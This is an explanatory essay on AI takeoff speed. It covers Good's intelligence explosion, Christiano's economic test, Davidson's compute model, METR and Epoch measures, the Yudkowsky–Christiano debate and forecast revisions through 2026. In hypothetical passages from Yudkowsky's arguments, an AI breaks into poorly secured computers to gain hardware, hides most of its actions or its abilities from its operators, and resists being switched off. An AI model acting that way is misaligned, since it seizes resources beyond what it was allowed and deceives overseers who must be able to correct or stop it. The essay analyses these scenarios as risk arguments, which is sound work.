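# Fast or gradual AI takeoff, and how it would spread across the economy and creative work

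## What AI takeoff is and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers use the term for the period in which AI transforms the economy, which may come later or last longer. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the phrase in a more measurable way, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

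Researchers use the term "timelines" for the question of when takeoff begins, which is separate from how fast it goes. Someone could expect human-level AI in forty years and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the most capable people) a week later, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of slow improvement.

### Speed, continuity and what the curve tracks

The speed of a takeoff is measured by how long it lasts. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises in small steps that past trends would predict. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of surprise. A breakthrough that nobody foresaw, followed by decades of modest gains, would be discontinuous but slow. A takeoff could also be continuous but fast, with capability rising very quickly along a smooth curve. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares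 this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than its neighbour a millimetre away.

Many people say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, which makes takeoff speed harder to discuss. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could easily be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one.

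It can also be unclear what is supposed to be taking off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. People can expect very long gaps between these. The report cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap presumably reflects an expectation that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, will be slow. Part of it may come from the wording of the questions, which Sarma and colleagues note can by itself shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

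### Yardsticks for speed

The oldest common measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. By that scale, much of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate. The scale is simple but hard to apply, because there is no agreed definition of "human-level" AI. AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there is no obvious point at which to start counting.

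An estimate of takeoff speed is hard to interpret without its start and end points. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, measured the time from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could perform 100%. He put the chance that this would take less than three years at about 50%. When he counted only the tasks in AI research and development, the chance fell to about 30%. Both estimates come from the same forecast. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time it could perform 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development and would reach 100% sooner.

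In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for takeoff speed. A takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles within a four-year period that ends before its first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The present rate is roughly 3%, the starting figure in Christiano's essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after a decade, whereas at 19% it would reach more than five times its starting size in that decade. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore means growth at about six times today's rate, followed by still faster growth. CeSIA reports that Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

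Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those millennia are sparse, but if they are roughly right, a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

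However, output is a questionable proxy for what AI can do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in output. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output then rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. The economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four, so the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

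Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, objects to the test for a different reason. In his exchange with Christiano, he predicts that regulation and reluctant adopters will keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, so he expects "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". If he is right, the test's result would come too late for anyone to use.

A newer measure of takeoff speed counts how many years of ordinary AI progress happen in one year, without relying on a human-level threshold or economic data. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* defines a "year of progress" as what a year has recently delivered from better software and more computing power together. It estimates how many such years AI could fit into twelve months through software improvements alone, once it has taken over AI research. Forethought puts the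 chance of at least three years of progress in twelve months at about 60%, and of at least ten years at about 20%. For the same amounts within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. These figures come from a model whose main inputs are judgement calls, and they cover only AI capability. Estimates of this kind also need a stated baseline, because if progress has already doubled in pace, a "year" at the new rate equals two at the old one.

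### The shape of the curve

People on every side of the argument talk about steep curves, but quite different curves can be steep. The table below compares four quantities that start at 1 and double in the first year. It shows how many years from the start each one takes to reach a given multiple.

| Type of growth | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× | 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the same amount added every year | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 1,023 |
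| Exponential: every doubling takes one year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Faster than exponential: doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year | 1 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| Hyperbolic: every doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.998 |

The last two rows look similar at first and then diverge. The third quantity reaches about a billion after four years and keeps growing forever, but it always remains finite. The hyperbolic quantity doubles infinitely many times within two years, and its formula gives no value after that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that a hyperbola might fit part of the growth well until some limit intervenes. He also shows that rising growth rates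 are weak evidence for a hyperbola. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued. For a true singularity, the time an AI system takes to produce its successor would have to shrink towards zero.

Exponential growth causes the most confusion in practice because, on an ordinary graph, it always seems to have just taken off. Wherever the graph stops, the last doubling accounts for about half of the total height, and the earlier history looks almost flat. A graph drawn three doublings earlier would show the same bend at an earlier date. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve becomes a straight line. Yearly gains keep getting larger even when exponential growth is steady, so the evidence for acceleration is a doubling time that gets shorter.

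Chan and colleagues work through such a case, supposing that AI has fully automated AI research, that a measure of software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, and that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only two weeks. After nine doublings, some 17 months in, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This growth is hyperbolic, and if it continued without limit, it would reach infinity at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down as it approaches that point, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

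Even whether a doubling time is shortening depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and for most measures of AI ability there is no agreement on which scale is the natural one, or whether one exists.

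### How the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index work

Two measures carry much of the evidence on the pace of AI, and both have this problem in some form.

The first is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR assembles a set of computer tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and they fail more often on the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating a system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system may well finish those tasks in a few minutes, so the horizon does not show how long it can work unattended. A stricter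 threshold, such as 80%, gives a much shorter horizon for the same system.

The tasks in the set go up to about 16 hours of human time, and METR does not regard the current set as usable for longer horizons. Longer tasks would fix this, at some expense, but they would not fix a problem that Ord raises. The horizon resembles what engineers call mean time between failures, which can rise rapidly even when the underlying improvement is steady. If the share of working hours in which a system fails drops from 4% to 3%, 2% and then 1%, its average time between failures goes from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, and one more step of the same size makes it infinite. That is hyperbolic growth, but the system has only become reliable at one kind of work. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or anything creative, none of which the tasks test.

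Any single AI benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) is informative for only a few years, because early systems score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks in one statistical model. Each AI system has a single ability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. Epoch fits all these numbers together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Because many systems have scores on several benchmarks, the model can link easy old tests to hard new ones and place even systems with no benchmark in common on one scale.

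The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for Elo. A system at 150 is therefore not meaningfully a fifth more capable than one at 125, and a straight line on the index cannot settle whether underlying progress is linear or exponential, but it can show whether frontier systems gain more points a year than they used to. A single number hides uneven capabilities, and the index covers only what benchmarks test, which tends to be work with easily checked answers. Chan and colleagues caution that success on benchmarks does not always carry over into productivity at work.

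Neither measure can show what caused an acceleration. The curve might bend upwards because AI has begun to improve AI, or only because companies have bought more chips.

Those who expect an abrupt takeoff think AI will change little until some system crosses a threshold of generality, and will then outstrip humanity too quickly for anyone to respond. Christiano and others expect a continuous takeoff that becomes fast. Each system would be only somewhat better than the last, but the improvements would come at shorter and shorter intervals and visibly transform the economy along the way. On the gradual view, AI may keep improving quickly, but physical limits, slow experiments and slow adoption would spread its effects over decades.

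## The case for an abrupt takeoff

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the published version of Good's 1965 argument, opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because such a machine could design its own successors, Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

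### A machine that designs better machines

Good's reasoning makes a second, better machine likely, but it doesn't establish how much better that machine would be. If the first redesign improves an AI by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, even an endless series of redesigns would leave it only about 21% better than at the start. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the question as one of returns, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

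In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. After what he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of that effort itself, so each gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on recalcitrance staying fairly low around the human level.

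Self-improvement may not lead to an abrupt takeoff. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, and Yudkowsky works out what would happen if the same were true of intelligence. Suppose an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then yield a gain of about 13.8. If the AI adds those 13.8 units to its million and tries again, the gain grows by about 0.00001. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

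Yudkowsky's reply draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it seems to have produced steady gains in intelligence without exponentially larger brains. People have since advanced science and technology at a roughly exponential pace with brains they could not upgrade. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to collecting interest on a bond without reinvesting it. An AI that rewrites its own methods would be reinvesting, and he argues that its progress should then either peter out or accelerate out of control, because steady progress at a pace people can follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

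One reader of that essay objected that compound growth can have any rate, so no particular rate separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by arguing that the range of possible speeds is enormous and humans could manage only a tiny part of it, much as temperatures that suit life are rare in the universe. This argument works only for someone who knows almost nothing about the likely speed. Another commenter pointed out that people would do all the work on AI for years beforehand, and that the AI would still depend on the human economy for parts. That is a good reason to expect a takeoff to begin at a human pace, but not necessarily to continue at one.

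### Thresholds and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's usual illustration of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In his account in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), the pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. When they drew it out a final twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down. If k had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

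The same arithmetic would apply to an AI whose improvements lead to further improvements. The table below starts with 100 improvements and assumes each one leads, on average, to k more in the next round.

| k | New improvements in round 10 | In round 100 | In round 1,000 | Total, including the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 37 | fewer than 1 | 10,000 |
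| 1.01 | 110 | 270 | 2.1 million | no limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | 1.4 million | more than 10⁴³ | no limit |

How abrupt this would be in calendar time depends on how long each round takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out after a delay, and k was above 1 only because of them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects AI to have both slow and fast routes to improvement too. Building new chip factories takes years, but an AI could quickly rewrite its software or rent more computers. His abrupt takeoff requires improvement through the fast routes to sustain itself without waiting for new factories.

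He offers the reactor only as an analogy. Uranium bricks are all alike, but an AI could not make the same software improvement twice, so its k would change as it improved itself. It might well fall as the easy improvements ran out, which makes the returns to AI research a central issue in the debate.

Christiano objected in the 2021 exchange that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The table gives him some support. When k is 0.9, each improvement that human researchers make eventually leads to ten in total, and when k is 0.99 it leads to a hundred, so AI research would speed up visibly before k passed the threshold of 1. Fermi's instruments also showed higher and higher plateaus before the threshold. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in k near 1 makes a huge difference to what follows, and that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour.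 The length of that stage depends on how quickly k rises, which can't be estimated from the analogy. AI researchers also have no theory comparable to the one Fermi used to work out where the threshold lay.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, yet humans have been to the Moon. If a modest change to a brain can have such an effect, a modest change to an AI system might too. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second quadrupling led to mathematics and spaceships. He also converts the evolutionary timescale to that of AI research, though he admits the conversion is forced. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees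 diverged are about 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of the history of AI research is about one year.

In 2008, Yudkowsky said that this evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, since a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations. He thought better models of other minds might have led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for wit.

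An obvious objection to the comparison with chimpanzees is that no human reached the Moon alone either. People are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so much of their advantage may come from accumulated culture. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses once, AI could not repeat the gain by having a better brain. Yudkowsky argues both sides at length, but his main answer is that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. They share knowledge slowly, through words, while AI systems could copy themselves by the thousand and transfer whole skills. He points to the printing press, which seems to have brought large gains long after people had speech and writing. Those gains took centuries, however, so they are better evidence of room for improvement than of rapid improvement.

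Christiano explains the leap differently. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI companies want useful systems and would look for such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs excellent products for years before hiring a sales department. Its sales would then jump overnight, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

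Yudkowsky answered that we can still learn something about intelligence from the case. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also build nuclear plants, so he argued that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it vastly more general. AI developers might come across something similar. This is a reasonable argument that a jump is possible, but a single case that arose under such different pressures is weak evidence of how likely one is. Alexander, who was otherwise sympathetic to both men, came away thinking that the analogy should not be given much weight.

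### A missing insight

Generality might also depend on an idea nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. A team with the right insight into intelligence could pull far ahead of those without it. He expected a further jump once an AI understood AI theory well enough to have such insights about its own design.

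In the 2021 exchange he gave examples of inventions whose near-misses were worth very little. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also cited two programs from the AI company DeepMind that leapt past the earlier trend in their fields: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

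These are hand-picked cases, and some have special explanations. Few people were working on powered flight, and a fission bomb needs a minimum amount of material to explode. When many well-funded teams compete to build something valuable, a partly working version usually comes first. Language models seem to fit this pattern. Developers have improved them largely by training similar systems with more data and computing power, and they became useful for a wide range of tasks without anyone finding a single insight that unlocked general intelligence.

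A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated part of this in 2008. He suspected that an AI's code would be short and already well optimised, while its "mind" would consist of a vast number of learned numerical values that even the AI could not easily understand or redesign. Modern neural networks are much like this. He conceded that such an AI might still build a better successor, and another commenter replied that it doesn't matter whether that is called self-improvement.

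Yudkowsky's response to language models was that their generality is broad but "weirdly shallow", and that a deeper kind remains to be found. Almost no amount of gradual progress could refute this reply, because each new system might still lack the deeper kind. The reply is more useful when someone names what is missing. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do throughout their lives. In the discussion under *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, a commenter accepts that language models lack this ability but doubts that the lack would hold back progress from one model to the next. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could train the next model on all of it a month later. Human knowledge also grew mostly by each generation teaching the next.

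### Hardware overhang

An insight would matter more if the computers needed to exploit it already existed. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls this a computing overhang. Computing power might keep getting cheaper for decades while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. Once someone writes it, there would be enough hardware to run so many copies that AIs soon outnumber people, and they may think thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

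*Hard Takeoff* describes a related route, in which a slow AI gets more hardware. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors has worked out improvements to itself that would take it fifty years to carry out. It then rents a much larger cluster or breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also take effect across much more hardware, which could carry the AI over the threshold. Software can spread to thousands of extra machines in minutes, while hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

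All this assumes a lot of spare hardware. If the first human-level AI already needs a large share of the world's suitable chips, it cannot multiply itself a thousandfold overnight. Yudkowsky argued in 2013, though he was unsure, that an AI using so much hardware must have inefficient software, so it would have more to gain from improving its methods.

Language models have weakened the original argument, since their developers already train them on as much hardware as they can afford. But language models may have strengthened another version of it, in which somebody discovers a much more efficient method and could run it right away in the data centres built for language models.

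### What the abrupt view predicts beforehand

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which they resumed in person in 2011, was largely about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson, an economist, expected growth to spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might outgrow the rest of the world, because a small lead becomes a large one when improvement is fast enough. In his 2013 account, a project that is seven days ahead when its AI takes off could become powerful enough to shut down its rivals.

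This depends on how easily ideas spread. Yudkowsky observes that China could grow faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge, whereas chimpanzees could not import human genes and fell further behind. AI projects would be like separate species if they kept their methods secret and built incompatible systems. He acknowledges that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, which made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

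He also expected AI to have little economic effect before takeoff, so he objected to Christiano's economic test. He thought that better translation, for instance, would not remove barriers to trade, and that the most advanced systems would be research prototypes rather than products. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to resist being switched off.

Parts of this picture do not match what has happened so far. Several companies sell language models of similar ability, and rivals often catch up with a new one within months. Millions of people use these systems long before any of them could take over the world. Abilities have also arrived separately. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction after it has greatly improved itself, and then uses the result to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, largely solved the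 prediction problem in 2020, with no takeoff before or after. This does not refute the scenario, because designing molecular machines is much harder, but it shows that one of the scenario's steps did not need general intelligence.

On the other hand, world output has stayed on its old trend, as he predicted. If there were a threshold ahead, progress would still look gradual until AI reached it. Yudkowsky suggests treating each advance that fails to set off an explosion as modest evidence that the next one will fail too, using Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After ten such failures, the rule gives a one in twelve chance that the next advance will set off an explosion, but a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten will. The count of ten is arbitrary, and the rule doesn't account for how AI works, so these figures only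 illustrate why a record without explosions is less reassuring about the long run than about the next advance.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky's latest major statement, written with Nate Soares, mainly argues that a superintelligence built by any group with methods like today's will kill everyone. This could be true even if takeoff is gradual. In 2021, Yudkowsky had already allowed that crude AI might conceivably double the world economy over four years before general AI arrived, but he thought everyone would still die.

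## The case for a continuous takeoff that becomes fast

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is mainly about the years before superintelligence. He thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrived, whereas people who expected an abrupt takeoff imagined it arriving in a world much like that of 2018. He therefore described a "slow" takeoff as one in which AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected that these effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect them to come later, counting from today.

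Christiano argues that before anyone builds a superintelligent system, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse. That system would still be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and it would raise economic growth and military power almost as much as the better one would. It would also have had a slightly worse predecessor, and so on. To skip these stages, a developer would have to find an enormous improvement that every competitor had missed, even though all of them were trying to make AI more useful.

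His economic test turns this into a prediction that world output will complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The intervals must not overlap, because output will normally double over any four years that include a one-year doubling, which would make the prediction true almost by definition.

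Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to the same essay, a gradual takeoff would let researchers try out safety methods on weaker systems and let governments see what was coming, but so many companies and states would be involved that nobody would control the outcome. In an abrupt takeoff, researchers would have to prepare those methods without testing them first, and whoever built the first system might control everything that followed.

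### Whether weaker systems would have large effects

Yudkowsky used the Wright brothers and Bitcoin to argue that a slightly worse precursor may have almost no impact. Alexander illustrates the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rate of progress is constant, but when it goes from 5 to 15 the result is a paper in a minor journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200 it transforms society.

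Some thresholds might depend on the AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. If it expects them to catch it, it will do nothing suspicious and will look well behaved. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything might act immediately. He also points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, since trials and approval take most of the time.

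The vaccine example, like Yudkowsky's point about regulation and reluctant adopters, counts more against Christiano's economic test than against his view of AI progress. The hidden AI example is more troubling for that view, because what the operators see would change abruptly even if the AI's abilities did not. However, the example assumes an AI that already has aims its operators would oppose and can judge how likely they are to catch it. Earlier systems might try to deceive people and fail, which would give some warning.

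A much better algorithm could also cause a jump. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader suggested that researchers might be solving some crucial part of the problem with a method whose computing requirements grow far too quickly with the size of the problem. Replacing that method could bring a sudden gain, especially if the necessary computers already existed. Christiano asked for examples, since he knew of none with a significant economic impact. He said that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to the abrupt view, and that he would probably change his mind substantially if such cases were common. The reader could offer only an unpublished result from his own research, which he doubted would be commercially useful. He added that problems many people care about rarely see such jumps, because researchers have usually found nearly optimal methods for them already.

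### What earlier technologies can show

Christiano also relied on the history of technology. Britain's economic output follows a fairly smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs, computers and ships also improved gradually. Alexander notes that Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has collected many such examples. They suggest that large jumps are unusual when people work hard on a valuable technology. But someone who wants a different answer can choose different examples, such as nuclear weapons. Alexander compares this argument to a tennis match in which each side keeps returning the other's analogies.

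Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that past trends depended on human minds that hardly changed. His example was Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. If the engineers had thought a million times faster, and thinking had been the only thing holding them back, each doubling would have taken about 47 seconds. They would still have had to wait for factories and experiments, but there would be no reason to expect the old doubling time to continue.

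This is a good reason not to extend old trends through a period in which AI takes over research, but it doesn't show that those trends would break suddenly. If AI made engineers 10% more productive one year, 30% the next and 100% the year after, the trend would bend upwards over several years. A continuous takeoff can become fast in this way, without any single system being far ahead of its predecessor.

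### Davidson's model of the feedback

Davidson's 2023 model quantifies a continuous takeoff that becomes fast. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling both quadruples effective compute.

In the model, AI can perform a larger share of human tasks as effective compute grows. Some of those tasks are in AI research and chip design, so automating them adds to the effort going into better algorithms and hardware. Effective compute then grows faster, and AI can take over further tasks sooner. Companies that see AI becoming more useful will also spend more on chips and research, which speeds up this growth further.

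Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs a thousand times more effective compute to go from performing 20% of all cognitive tasks to performing 100%. If effective compute grows fourfold every year, this takes about five years. If feedback from AI's own help raises average growth to tenfold a year, it takes three. The result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs: how much more effective compute AI needs and how much automation speeds up progress.

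Davidson estimated a roughly even chance that this step would take less than three years. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since he made it when AI could do far less research than it can today. It is also about what AI could readily do, so it leaves out much of the delay before companies and governments would use AI.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a much shorter takeoff. It came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Alexander, who helped write it, summarises it in *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence six to nine months later, by early 2028. Even at that speed, each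 stage grows out of the one before.

The group had some reason to think it could forecast well. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a description of the next five years that had turned out broadly right by 2025, in Alexander's judgement. It had some clear misses, including a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened. Forecasting steady improvement is also easier than forecasting when a feedback loop will take hold, and *Introducing AI 2027* is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

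AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In the new model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. An intelligence explosion follows.

A Japanese trade article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The three years between them are only a rough guide to the length of the takeoff, because both dates are highly uncertain. Still, this takeoff is considerably slower than the one in *AI 2027*.

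The dates soon began to move back toward the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A larger change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes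 these forecasts and Lifland's remark that, if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He had previously given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one in the new data.

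Within about a year, the group pushed its forecasts back by several years and brought them forward again. Changes this large show how little anyone can rely on a particular date, even if it is sensible to revise forecasts when the evidence changes. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the result a lot. The forecasters also relied heavily on one report, and outsiders cannot check how much weight it deserves because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence behind it.

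The writer Ramez Naam presents evidence on the other side in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the group's forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would have suggested. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier. If he is right, AI could keep improving quickly on tests and still be some way from taking over a laboratory's work.

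### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano's forecasts have also moved much earlier. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow down. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same level of AI, but the change is large either way. Describing his most obvious mistake, he said that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes both November remarks.

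Christiano attributed his latest change of mind to METR's report and to how well AI had begun to do at research in mathematics and computer science. In the second of three public lectures that month, he argued that AI had brought more mathematical advances in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But machine learning also attracts far more money and attention, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research.

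Rapid progress in mathematics makes a similar surge in AI research more plausible, but it doesn't show how large that surge would be, because ideas in AI research can be harder to test. A proof needs little equipment, and a computer can often check it. An idea for training a better AI may need a large and expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

Christiano's lectures also describe a slower route to superintelligence that needs no feedback loop. He thinks the present pace can't last forever, but sees no evidence that it will slow within four years. If AI improves over those four years as it has since 2018, he expects the world could have billions of AI systems that think much faster than the best people and outperform them at everything. Self-improvement might shorten this to a year or less. Someone who rejects the one-year forecast would still have to explain why the longer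 trend should stop.

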